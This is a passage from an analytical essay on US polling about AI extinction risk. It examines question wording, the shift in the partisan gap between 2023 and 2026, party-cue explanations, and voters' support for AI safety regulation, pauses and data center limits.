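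The best solution is to report the middle option separately. If a pollster has to combine answers, it should at least say which ones it combined.

How easily people can answer "not sure" matters too, but less. Quinnipiac's four answers add up to 98 percent, so almost everybody took a side. In YouGov's March poll, 41 percent were concerned, 45 percent weren't, and about 14 percent didn't say. Among people who took a side, 74 percent were concerned in Quinnipiac's poll and 48 percent in YouGov's. This narrows the 32-point difference between the polls by only about 5 points.

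### What "concerned" measures

In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent were somewhat concerned.

Critics objected at the time that this wording mixes how likely people think extinction is with how bad they think it would be. As with the word "moderate", two people who both put the chance at 1 percent could give opposite answers, one because extinction would be terrible and the other because it is unlikely. Since nearly everyone thinks extinction would be bad, the critics expected the wording to raise reported concern.

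People were probably not judging extinction separately from their other worries about AI. In March 2026, 80 percent of adults told Quinnipiac that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI in general, according to the news site Texas Scorecard (2026). Six months later, 73 percent were concerned about AI threatening human survival. Extinction is only one of many reasons to worry about AI, so I would expect a much bigger drop if people were judging it separately.

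Some answers to the survival question probably reflect how people feel about AI as a whole. Alarming news over the summer may also have influenced the answers.

YouGov's results suggest the same. In 2023, at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more Americans than AI did, so many people must have been concerned about several at once. Levels of concern also don't follow the rules of probability. AI is a technology, so anyone who fears that AI will end the human race should also fear that a technology will. Yet 46 percent were concerned about AI in 2023, and only 41 percent about "a technology" in March 2026. People may have become less worried in between, but naming AI may also bring to mind a particular disaster that "a technology" doesn't.

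The Risk question has a milder version of the same problem, since in everyday speech "great risk" can mean a likely outcome or a terrible one. Of the extinction questions in the table, only Jain's is clearly about probability.

This could also distort the comparison between parties. If Democrats are quicker to say they are concerned because they dislike AI companies or Trump's handling of AI, the parties will differ more in stated concern than in how likely they think extinction is. Pollsters could separate the two by asking each person for a percentage, though many people answer "50 percent" when they mean they have no idea.

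### Testing the wording

The best way to measure the effect of wording is to give randomly chosen groups different versions of a question in the same survey. YouGov did this in a follow-up poll in April 2023, but the question was about a six-month pause in some AI development rather than extinction. Support for the pause was 58 percent in the group that got the plain question, 61 percent in the group that also read an argument for the pause, and 60 percent in the group that read arguments on both sides.

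So the extra arguments hardly mattered, which is mildly reassuring about polls that mention recent warnings before asking for an opinion. But the experiment didn't test the central question of how answers would differ if half of a sample were asked about AI that "could threaten" humanity and the other half about AI that "will destroy" it.

The Wisconsin survey comes closer, because the same people answered several versions of the question. Forty-nine percent thought AI would be mostly or very risky for society, 35 percent for the average American, and 24 percent, about half the figure for society, for themselves. When the question was about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, the figure for society was 40 percent. Neither the news nor the choice of panel can explain these differences.

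### Where the parties overlap

Wording seems to change the totals on extinction much more than it changes the partisan gap. In September, 70 percent of Harris voters and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, a gap of 10 points. In March, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned about a technology ending the human race, a gap of 9 points. The gaps are similar, but only the September question found majorities in both groups. A pollster can create or remove such a result by making the question easier or harder to agree with.

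A simple model helps to compare party gaps between polls with different overall levels of worry. Suppose that worry about AI follows a bell curve in each party, and that people give the worried answer to a question when their worry exceeds that question's threshold. The two parties' curves would then be 0.27 standard deviations apart in the Politico poll and 0.23 apart in YouGov's March poll, which is practically the same.

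If the two parties' distributions are a quarter of a standard deviation apart, the gap between them is about 10 points when half of people meet the threshold, but only about 5 points when nearly nine in ten do. Very high totals make the parties look closer than they are. That can't explain the agreement in the Wisconsin survey, though, because its stricter count was close to 50 percent, where the model predicts a 10-point gap, and the measured gap was under 2 points. With about 800 people in each party, the margin of error on that gap would be about 5 points before weighting, so a true gap of 10 points is unlikely.

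The Annenberg survey, which has the advantage of a probability-based panel, also shows little partisan disagreement about AI's overall effect. Forty-one percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans expected it to be negative for the country. That 5-point gap is within its margin of error, which is about 7 points after allowing for weighting.

The parties are much further apart on whether the risks of AI are "very serious". In September, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans said they were. In the bell-curve model, that gap is 0.63 standard deviations, more than twice the gap in the Politico poll. YouGov (2026) interviewed 1,559 adult citizens from its opt-in panel for a similar survey in July. If the September poll included about 500 people from each party, the margin of error on the 24-point gap would be about 6 points, so chance can't explain the gap.

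This may be partly because many Republicans chose a milder answer than "very serious." A broad question about AI's risks also covers subjects on which the parties already disagree. In the Annenberg survey, 58 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans expected AI to harm the environment, a gap of 21 points, and the gap on jobs was 16 points. But answers to the Wisconsin question, which was just as broad, showed almost no gap, so either the strength of the answer matters a lot or the parties moved apart between October 2025 and September 2026.

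In the AP-NORC poll, most Democrats and most Republicans thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about three quarters of Democrats and only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Human control is easy to agree on because hardly anyone opposes it. Saying that AI is moving too fast comes closer to criticising the companies and the president.

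The evidence that Republicans and Democrats agree about extinction risk is strongest when pollsters ask whether AI could threaten humanity or poses at least a moderate risk to it. It is weaker when they ask whether people are concerned that AI will end humanity. In September, YouGov found that 61 percent of liberals but only 44 percent of conservatives were concerned about this. Most people in both parties probably would not say that extinction is likely. With a national total of 27 percent and a party gap like the one in the Politico poll, about 31 percent of Democrats and 23 percent of Republicans would say so.

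## How the partisan gap has moved since 2023

Few pollsters have repeated a question about AI and broken down the answers by politics each time. Our World in Data, a research site that charts long-run trends, notes that comparable long-term data on AI opinion is rare. YouGov has the best series on extinction risk, and it does not show Republican and Democratic views converging.

In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity. In September 2026, 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives did. The share of liberals who were concerned went from 3 points below the conservative share to 17 points above it, a 20-point swing that came almost entirely from the 19-point rise among liberals.

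A swing that large is unlikely to be due to chance. If each survey included about 300 liberals and 370 conservatives, the margin of error on the change in the gap would be about 11 points, or perhaps 13 after weighting. But the conservatives' 3-point lead in 2023 is well within its own margin of error, so the two groups may have been level then.

### Ideology is not party

Many Democrats call themselves moderates, and YouGov's comparison leaves moderates out. Comparing the two ends of the political spectrum usually gives a bigger gap than comparing the two parties. The gap between Democrats and Republicans on this question was therefore probably smaller than 17 points in September 2026.

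Changes in how people identify themselves could also shift these results. YouGov weights its samples by party identification at a baseline date, and the Republican share of that baseline rose from 28 percent for its April 2023 survey to 33 percent for one in early 2026. If that reflects real growth, about 15 percent of the Republican group is new. Even if the newcomers were 20 points less worried than the rest of the group, they would lower its average by only 3 points. Similar changes in who identifies as liberal could explain a little of the 19-point rise, but not most of it.

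Several polls have asked Democrats and Republicans about AI's threat to humanity, but in different words. For August 2023 there is a YouGov poll of registered voters, covered in iHeart's *Most Americans Concerned About Rapid Artificial Intelligence Growth* (2023). Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* has figures from 2025. The bell-curve model of worry, in which each question sets a different threshold, can put these polls on roughly the same scale:

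| When | Answer counted | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | AI could someday threaten the human race's existence | 75% | 78% | −0.10 |
| 2025 | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% | 53% | 0.18 |
| Early 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | 0.23 |
| September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 70%* | 60%* | 0.27 |

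*A positive gap means that Democrats are more worried. An asterisk marks Harris and Trump voters.*

Each of these gaps could easily be off by 0.1 or 0.2, so the small increases after 2025 mean very little. The change since 2023 is harder to dismiss as error, and YouGov's ideological gap moved in the same direction, from −0.08 to 0.43 on this scale. Democrats have probably become more worried about extinction relative to Republicans, though by less than liberals have relative to conservatives.

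### A dip and a recovery

YouGov also asked its extinction question between those two dates. The published results for those surveys cover all adults, without a split by ideology:

| Interviews | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
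| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

*The November 2023 result is from YouGov (2023) and the late 2024 result from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. A dash means there is no figure to compare.*

After critics complained that the first of its two April 2023 surveys had primed people to worry, YouGov changed the second. It dropped a question about AI overtaking human intelligence, moved a question about a pause later in the survey, and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible. The total was the same in both surveys, so small differences in questionnaire design probably didn't create the later trend.

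Overall concern fell by about ten points between April 2023 and late 2024, then recovered. Concern among conservatives could also have dropped well below 45 percent before climbing back to 44, and concern among liberals may have risen by more than 19 points from a low in 2024. Without a breakdown by ideology for the surveys that recorded the dip, it is impossible to tell when liberals overtook conservatives.

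The recovery seems to have started in spring 2025. YouGov found a 6-point rise in concern about extinction between March and June, about as large as chance alone could produce. But the share expecting AI to have negative effects on society also rose, from 40 percent to 47 percent, and a separate survey changed direction at around the same time.

Jason Jeffrey Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, runs that survey and pays for it himself. Since April 2024 he has asked 11 people a day, recruited through the research website Prolific, how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence." *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024), since updated with data to May 2026, reports answers from 8,551 people on a scale from −3 to +3. Average support rose until 18 April 2025, give or take a few weeks, and then fell by almost one point a year.

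In Jones's data, Republicans' average support for AI development moved above Democrats' in December 2024, a month after Trump won the election, and stayed there. The exact month is uncertain because there were only about 330 respondents a month, but the difference in trend between the parties is statistically clear. This switch seems to have come before the public as a whole turned against AI, so the two shifts may have different causes.

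### How the parties traded places

The National AI Opinion Monitor, led by researchers at Rutgers University, found a reversal in almost the same period. It ran three waves of surveys between October 2024 and August 2026. It interviewed 4,767 people in the first wave and 5,154 adults in the latest, which ran from 5 July to 1 August 2026.

In late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By summer 2026, Democratic confidence had fallen to 44 percent and Republican confidence had risen to 56 percent, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Overall confidence hardly changed and stood at 46 percent, because the two shifts cancelled out.

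The Rutgers team used the survey company PureSpectrum, which filled quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region from people who take surveys online. The researchers then weighted the results by those traits and by education, internet use and whether people live in cities, suburbs or the countryside. The sample is not random, so the levels in each wave could be wrong. The change between waves is more trustworthy, because subtracting one wave from another removes any bias that is the same in both. The partisan gap changed by 23 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points before weighting, based on about 1,500 people from each party per wave.

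The question isn't directly about extinction, and people may have understood it in different ways. AI doesn't act in anybody's interest the way a mayor does, so some respondents were probably judging the companies that make it or the government that promotes it. The gap reversed direction but grew only from 11 points to 12, and majorities of both parties still wanted strict regulation.

Pew Research Center's surveys of its probability-based panel show convergence by the definition used here, which seems at first to contradict all this. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reported that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, compared with 59 and 46 percent two years earlier. The gap shrank from 13 points to 1.

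Republicans had been the more worried party, but they were becoming less worried while Democrats became more so, and Pew happened to survey them when the two were about equally worried. Other questions show this more clearly. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports how many people in 2024 and February 2026 had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and how many had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

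| Worried or distrustful answer | Period | Change on the left | Change on the right | Gap at start | Gap at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 2023 to September 2026 | +19 | −1 | −3 | +17 |
| No confidence that AI acts in the public interest (Rutgers) | Late 2024 to summer 2026 | +12 | −11 | −11 | +12 |
| More concerned than excited (Anderson and Bishop) | 2023 to June 2025 | +5 | −9 | −13 | +1 |
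| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI (Pew Research Center) | 2024 to February 2026 | +20 | −9 | −16 | +13 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly (Pew Research Center) | 2024 to February 2026 | +6 | −7 | −1 | +12 |

*All figures are percentage points. A positive gap means that the left gave the worried or distrustful answer more often. YouGov's row compares liberals with conservatives, and the others compare Democrats with Republicans. The Rutgers row counts everyone who did not express confidence.*

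On all five questions, the right was more worried or distrustful at the start, and the left was by the end. On two of them, the first or last gap was a single point, which is no real difference. Whether the two sides converged or diverged depends on where the gap started and when the pollster stopped measuring.

The left and right have clearly moved apart on extinction risk, and nearly all the measured change was on the left. The left also moved more than the right on trust in government. The two sides moved about equally on the Rutgers question and on trust in companies, and the right moved more on Pew's question about concern and excitement.

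Pew's question is a poor substitute for one about extinction, though. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that in 2023, 42 percent of adults under 30 and 61 percent of those 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI. YouGov found the opposite age pattern on extinction in April 2023, when 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30 percent of those 65 and over. Many older people evidently disliked AI without expecting it to cause human extinction.

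More recent results on general attitudes are mixed. McClain and Park report that 52 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 50 percent a year earlier, but do not break this down by party. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41 percent in 2025 to 35 percent in 2026. Republicans were still the most trusting group, but their trust fell the most, so their gap with Democrats must have narrowed. If Republican trust keeps falling, the parties could converge after all, this time because Republicans have become more sceptical.

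The gaps are still small by American standards. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, an article on the 2026 Annenberg survey, reports partisan gaps of 65 to 76 points on other issues. Those are presumably among the most divisive issues, but a 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives still leaves many worried people on both sides.

### Following the party

One explanation for the gap is that people have picked up cues about which side of the AI argument their party is on. Political scientists have studied such party cues for decades.

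John Zaller gave the standard account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his model, most people don't have a finished opinion on every issue. They hear arguments from politicians and the media, reject those that clearly conflict with their existing loyalties, and answer a pollster with whatever comes to mind from the rest. People who follow politics closely move towards the shared view when leaders of both parties agree, but they move apart when leaders disagree, because they hear the most arguments and are best at recognising which ones come from their own side.

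Voters may agree with politicians because they choose politicians who share their views, or because they pick a politician first and adopt the politician's views afterwards. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz tested which came first using surveys that interviewed the same people several times. He found that voters often adopted the policy positions of politicians they already supported, and much more rarely switched politicians over a policy.

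The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen found an even stronger effect in experiments published in 2003. He showed liberal and conservative students a generous or a strict welfare policy. Liberals preferred the generous policy and conservatives the strict one when he didn't mention the parties, but students who were told which party supported the policy sided with their own party whatever the policy contained. They also denied that the party label had influenced them, though they thought it would influence other people. The students were reading about made-up policies, so the effect on ordinary voters who hear a familiar argument many times could be much weaker.

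Partisan cues could matter a lot on AI because few people had fixed opinions about it. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, combined a survey of 129 state legislators with case studies of early AI laws. They found broad support in both parties, which they attribute partly to the lack of established partisan cues on AI policy at that stage. If they are right, the near tie between liberals and conservatives in 2023 is what you would expect before the parties had taken sides.

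Trump has since sided with the AI industry, but not all Republicans have followed him. The Daily Herald's *The surprising issue driving a wedge between Trump and his MAGA base* describes Republican officials, from statehouses to Congress, warning that his support for the industry endangers jobs and children. Conservatives who listen to both Trump and these officials hear conflicting cues, which could be why conservatives' concern about extinction hardly changed.

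It could also hide a real effect. If three years of alarming news raised everyone's concern by 9 points, and Trump's enthusiasm for AI then raised liberals' concern by another 10 and lowered conservatives' by 10, liberals would end up 19 points higher and conservatives 1 point lower, as YouGov found. So the figures can't show whether Trump had no influence on conservatives or offset a rise in their concern.

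### Experiments with and without party names

To measure how much a party label changes people's views, researchers can describe the same AI policy to everyone, tell a random half that Trump or one of the parties supports it, and compare the answers. Few if any good experiments have done this for AI policy, so there is no reliable estimate of the effect on views about AI extinction risk or a pause.

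*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) tested whether partisans would excuse deceptive uses of AI by their own side. Some participants were told about deceptive uses by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republican ones. The study did not test reactions to a party's position on AI, but 41 percent of 1,477 participants who favoured the Republican Party agreed that the development and use of powerful AI should be stopped immediately for the time being. That is close to the 44 percent of Trump voters who wanted a pause in 2026, although some of the study's participants had presumably just read about AI being used to deceive voters.

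*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the Democratic Party in the US and the Greens in Germany were more supportive than other voters of moderating AI output. The researchers say this matches the party leaders' statements and is consistent with voters taking cues from them. It is equally consistent with people joining parties that already share their values, and Lenz needed repeated interviews to distinguish between these explanations.

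Experiments on other subjects show that party cues still affect people's opinions. Ma and Miles (2025) randomly varied the parties' positions on an imaginary trade agreement, and people supported it less when their own party opposed it or the other party supported it. If the same is true of AI, Trump's support for rapid development could make Democrats less supportive of it even if no Democratic leader takes a position. This would fit the polling series, in which most of the movement was on the left.

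Politico and Public First have also measured Trump's influence in a randomized experiment on taxes. Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* reports that the median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month more in taxes for a bill he endorsed. Republican lawmakers had less effect, by some measures less than half as much. But people may be swayed more easily on the details of a tax bill than on whether a technology could kill them.

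*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that left out political parties. In late 2024, the researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They randomly showed people an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about the economic effects of AI and automation, or no statement. They attributed each statement to a fictitious politician so that nobody would connect it with a real leader.

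Without a statement, 64 percent of respondents wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People who began with a favourable view of AI responded more to the pessimistic statement, and those who began with an unfavourable view responded more to the optimistic one, so the statements brought the two groups closer together.

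This indirectly supports the role of cues. If arguments alone tend to bring people's views closer together, something else probably drove American liberals and conservatives apart after 2024, and the names attached to those arguments are an obvious candidate. But Battiston and colleagues tested short statements about jobs and the economy, each read once, and they grouped participants as optimists and pessimists, not as Republicans and Democrats.

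The missing experiment would be fairly cheap to run. A pollster could ask 1,000 Republicans whether they support a pause, ask another 1,000 the same question after telling them that Trump opposes it, and measure the difference to within about 4 points. Doing the same with Democrats would show whether his opposition makes them more supportive of a pause.

### Who is in charge

People can also react to a change of government without taking any cue about AI. A Democrat who knows nothing of Trump's views on AI may still think it is more dangerous when his administration oversees it. Jones similarly suggests that support for powerful new technologies may depend on how much power people's own party has in Washington.

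This explanation has better evidence than any other. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54 to 74 percent after the White House changed hands, while the Republican share fell from 70 to 61 percent. Democrats had evidently not lost faith in regulators generally, since Anderson and Bishop report that 54 percent of them trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively in March 2025, while only 36 percent trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 54 percent trusted the United States and a third trusted the EU.

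The pattern under Joe Biden also fits. The Blaze's *Progressives and conservatives have competing visions for technology's future* cites a poll from his presidency in which 66 percent of Democrats expected AI advances to benefit them personally, while Republicans were more sceptical about AI's effect on society. In Jones's data, the parties switched positions after the election but before Trump took office, when people knew who would be president but not yet what he would do about AI.

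Republicans became 9 points less likely to distrust the government on AI, but conservatives became only 1 point less likely to worry about extinction. Either distrust of the government is only weakly linked to worry about extinction, or something else was pushing conservatives' worries up.

Distrust of technology executives probably matters too, though it has changed less than distrust of the government. Democrats' lack of confidence in AI companies rose by 6 points, while their lack of confidence in the government rose by 20. In the Axios Harris Poll, an annual survey of company reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Axios (2026) also reports widening gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X.

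Anthropic is an exception, with a gap of only 1 point. It had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Democrats seem to be turning against companies they associate with Trump rather than AI companies in general, since a general turn should have given Anthropic a gap like OpenAI's. But one company is thin evidence, and far fewer people know Anthropic than Meta.

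### Jobs and data centers

Fear of losing work has grown. McClain and Park found that in 2026, 71 percent of adults expected AI to mean fewer jobs, up from 64 percent in 2024. In the Axios Harris Poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages.

But the partisan difference in job worries appeared too late to have started the reversal. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, used a Gallup panel of American workers and found no clear difference between the parties in perceived risk to their jobs through 2025. A gap of 4.2 points had appeared by the first quarter of 2026, more than a year after the parties crossed over in Jones's survey. Worries about jobs and extinction also don't always rise together. YouGov found that the share of workers expecting AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48 percent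 in August 2024 to 31 percent in June 2025, while concern about extinction rose.

Job fears could still widen the gap. Sophie Borwein and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians and found that beliefs about who will win and lose economically from AI already line up with political preferences (Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). Politicians could use this existing division.

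Age seems to explain little of the change, although Axios also suggests it as a factor because younger people lean left and have become more anxious about entry-level jobs. Between 2023 and 2025, concern about AI in Pew's surveys rose 5 points among adults under 30 and fell 7 points among those aged 50 to 64. Even if the share of adults under 30 were 10 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, and the share aged 50 to 64 were 10 points lower, these shifts would move the partisan gap by only about 1 point, compared with the actual change of 14.

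Data centers are a more plausible reason for Democrats in particular to sour on AI. They use a lot of electricity and water, and the parties disagreed about the environment long before data centers were built for AI. In early 2026, 75 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned about technology's effect on the environment. In written comments, some of Jones's respondents mentioned worries about utilities, a concern earlier studies had not recorded.

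A dispute over data centers and electricity bills could raise the number of people who say they are concerned about extinction, even though disliking data centers is not a logical reason to think extinction more likely. Answers about extinction probably depend partly on how people feel about AI in general.

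## What each side wants done

Democrats and Republicans can want the same AI laws even when they differ in how much they fear AI. In 2026 polls, they gave almost identical answers about safety tests, an off switch and waiting to build powerful systems until people can control them. They were roughly 20 to 25 points apart on whether AI is developing too fast, whether the government has regulated it enough and whether the United States should coordinate with other countries.

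### Stopping or slowing

The Quinnipiac University Poll gave people more choice than Politico's poll did. It interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), and offered four answers about what AI companies should do. Thirty percent said companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent said they should slow down. The other 23 percent chose one of the two remaining answers or had no opinion.

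At almost the same time, Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos asked 1,277 adults about a slowdown. Lange (2026) reports in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* that 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 percent a bad thing. Nearly a third weren't sure or didn't answer, even though 69 percent said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown.

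Quinnipiac's figures give a rough idea of how people who wanted a slowdown answered Politico's pause question. In the Politico poll, 48 percent chose a pause, 18 points more than chose to stop in Quinnipiac's. If everyone who wanted to stop would have chosen the pause, the extra 18 points could have come from people who wanted a slowdown. That would be fewer than four in ten of them, and the rest would have chosen to continue or picked neither option.

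That leaves a lot of room for party loyalty to affect the result. Suppose that 35 percent of Harris voters and 25 percent of Trump voters want to stop, and that 47 percent of each group want to slow down. The gap on the Pause question then depends on which way the middle group leans:

| Share of people wanting a slowdown who pick "pause" | Harris voters for a pause | Trump voters for a pause | Gap (points) |
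|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of Harris voters, 60% of Trump voters | 54% | 53% | 1 |
| Half of each group | 59% | 49% | 10 |
| 60% of Harris voters, 40% of Trump voters | 63% | 44% | 19 |

*The shares are invented to show the effect.*

People's opinions about stopping and slowing are the same in all three rows, but the gap between the parties ranges from 1 to 19 points. Politico's 14-point gap could come from a modest difference in how many people in each party want to stop, plus a small difference in how the rest answered when no option matched their view.

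"Slow down" has the same weaknesses as other middle options, and it can mean anything from a few extra weeks of testing to cutting the rate of progress by a factor of ten.

Support also depends on the conditions attached to a proposal. In AIPI's June poll of likely voters, 84 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans agreed with not building AI until people can control it, according to Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*. Taken literally, that could stop more work than a pause would, because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to control very capable systems. Yet in September, only 44 percent of Trump voters wanted a pause.

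Some of that difference probably comes from the wording, since a pause because AI is "good enough" would mean giving up benefits with no particular danger given as the reason. Many Republicans may accept a halt only if it depends on a safety test. But support might have been lower if AIPI's question had mentioned possible drawbacks, such as a ten-year wait or a Chinese lead in AI.

### Safety rules

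Rules for AI companies are more popular than a halt. Eighty-six percent of adults told Quinnipiac that companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 9 percent disagreed.

With total support at 86 percent, most Republicans almost certainly supported the standards. If three in ten adults are Republicans and everyone outside the party supported the standards, reaching that total would still require 53 percent of Republicans. The true share is surely higher, since some Democrats and independents must have opposed them. The same calculation for the 77 percent who wanted to stop or slow down gives a minimum of only 23 percent of Republicans, so that total doesn't show whether most Republicans agreed.

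Democrats and Republicans differed little in AIPI's results. Seventy-two percent of each party supported mandatory safety tests before release. Eighty-eight percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans supported a guaranteed off switch, and 87 and 82 percent, respectively, wanted Congress to address the loss of control over AI. With about 350 people in each party, gaps of 5 points are within the margin of error.

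Pollsters with less of a stake in the answer find much the same as AIPI, which favours stronger regulation and asks questions that are easy to agree with. In May, a Democratic firm and a Republican firm jointly ran a Fox News poll that made 1,002 registered voters choose between protecting the public interest and promoting innovation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans put the public interest first.

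The Rutgers survey in July offered a similar choice, between strict regulation because of AI's potential risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation. Fifty-nine percent of adults chose strict regulation and 25 percent chose minimal. Sixty-two percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans chose strict regulation. Overall support was too low to have narrowed the gap between the parties, as high support may have done in AIPI's poll. The small gap is striking because Republicans in the same survey had become much more confident than Democrats that AI would act in the public interest.

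Republicans also support giving the government fairly strong powers if the danger is specific. ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), a May survey of 750 Republican voters for an advocacy group, asked about an AI system that national security experts had found to pose a serious cyber or biological threat. Eighty-one percent thought the federal government should be able to delay its release, and 8 percent did not. Respondents were told that experts had already found the threat to be real, but in practice companies and regulators would be arguing about whether it was.

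### More rules than now

The gap between the parties widens when pollsters ask people to judge what the government has done so far. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. By early summer, Annenberg's figures were 80 and 58 percent. The 22-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points after allowing for weighting, so its 2-point fall since the spring is too small to show a real change.

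Two polls in October found gaps nearly as large. *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans supported stricter government regulation. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 people, in which 86 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans thought the government was doing too little.

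All three polls show majorities in both parties, so the parties overlap to that extent. But the gap of about 20 points needs explaining, because the same parties are only 5 points apart on strict regulation.

One likely reason is that "too little" and "stricter" are comparisons with current policy, which is Trump's. Annenberg's other answers support this. In the summer survey, 31 percent of Republicans and 12 percent of Democrats thought the amount of regulation was about right, while 9 percent of Republicans and 8 percent of Democrats thought there was too much. The additional Republicans who didn't ask for more regulation were satisfied with the existing amount rather than wanting less.

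Optimism about AI is another possible reason, since people who expect good things from it should see less need to regulate it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that, in its spring survey, 83 percent of people who expected AI's impact to be very negative thought the government had done too little, compared with 43 percent of those who expected it to be very positive. But the two parties differ by only a few points in what they expect, so optimism can explain only a small part of the partisan gap on regulation.

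In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, many Republicans wanted stricter AI rules but didn't blame the president for their absence. One third of Republicans thought Trump's administration wasn't taking AI's risks seriously enough, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the poll. Since 61 percent of Republicans supported stricter regulation, at least 28 percent supported it without making that criticism.

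Reuters/Ipsos began its interviews the day after Trump announced a voluntary agreement under which leading AI companies would accept outside safety assessments. So the agreement didn't remove the demand for stricter rules, though some people presumably hadn't heard of it yet. The agreement sets out no consequences for companies that break it, whereas Quinnipiac asked about *requiring* companies to meet safety standards.

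### Limits on data centers

Limiting data center construction would slow AI, even if people support the limits for other reasons. Such limits divide the parties more than almost any safety rule. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent of Democrats, 55 percent of independents and 43 percent of Republicans supported them.

Republicans are less keen on data centers near where they live. The share opposing new ones in their area rose from 39 to 54 percent between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, while among Democrats it rose from 57 to 69 percent. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people both times, and those people's answers changed by about as much as the totals, so a different mix of respondents can't explain the rise.

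### How fast is too fast?

Between 24 and 28 September, the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel about the speed of AI development. The margin of error was 2.9 points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 percent answered "too fast", 27 percent thought the speed was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow. The parties were about 25 points apart on "too fast".

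The parties were much closer four months earlier. In a YouGov (2026) poll from 29 May to 1 June, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 20-point difference between the two polls' party gaps. If AP-NORC interviewed about 800 people from each party and YouGov about 500, the margin of error on that difference would be 9 or 10 points after weighting. AP-NORC's question wasn't simply harder to agree with either, because the national totals are very similar. A Pew survey published in June, described in University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*, also found that about two thirds of adults said AI was advancing too fast.

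Trump may have caused some of the change. He spoke out against a slowdown in mid-September, between YouGov's poll and AP-NORC's, and he gave a clearer party cue on speed than on any other subject. If Republicans followed him and Democrats reacted against him, the parties could have moved apart without changing the national total.

This is suggestive but far from proof. The two pollsters use different panels and word their questions differently, and a lot else happened that summer. If YouGov repeated its own question and still found a gap near 5 points, the differences between the pollsters would be the better explanation.

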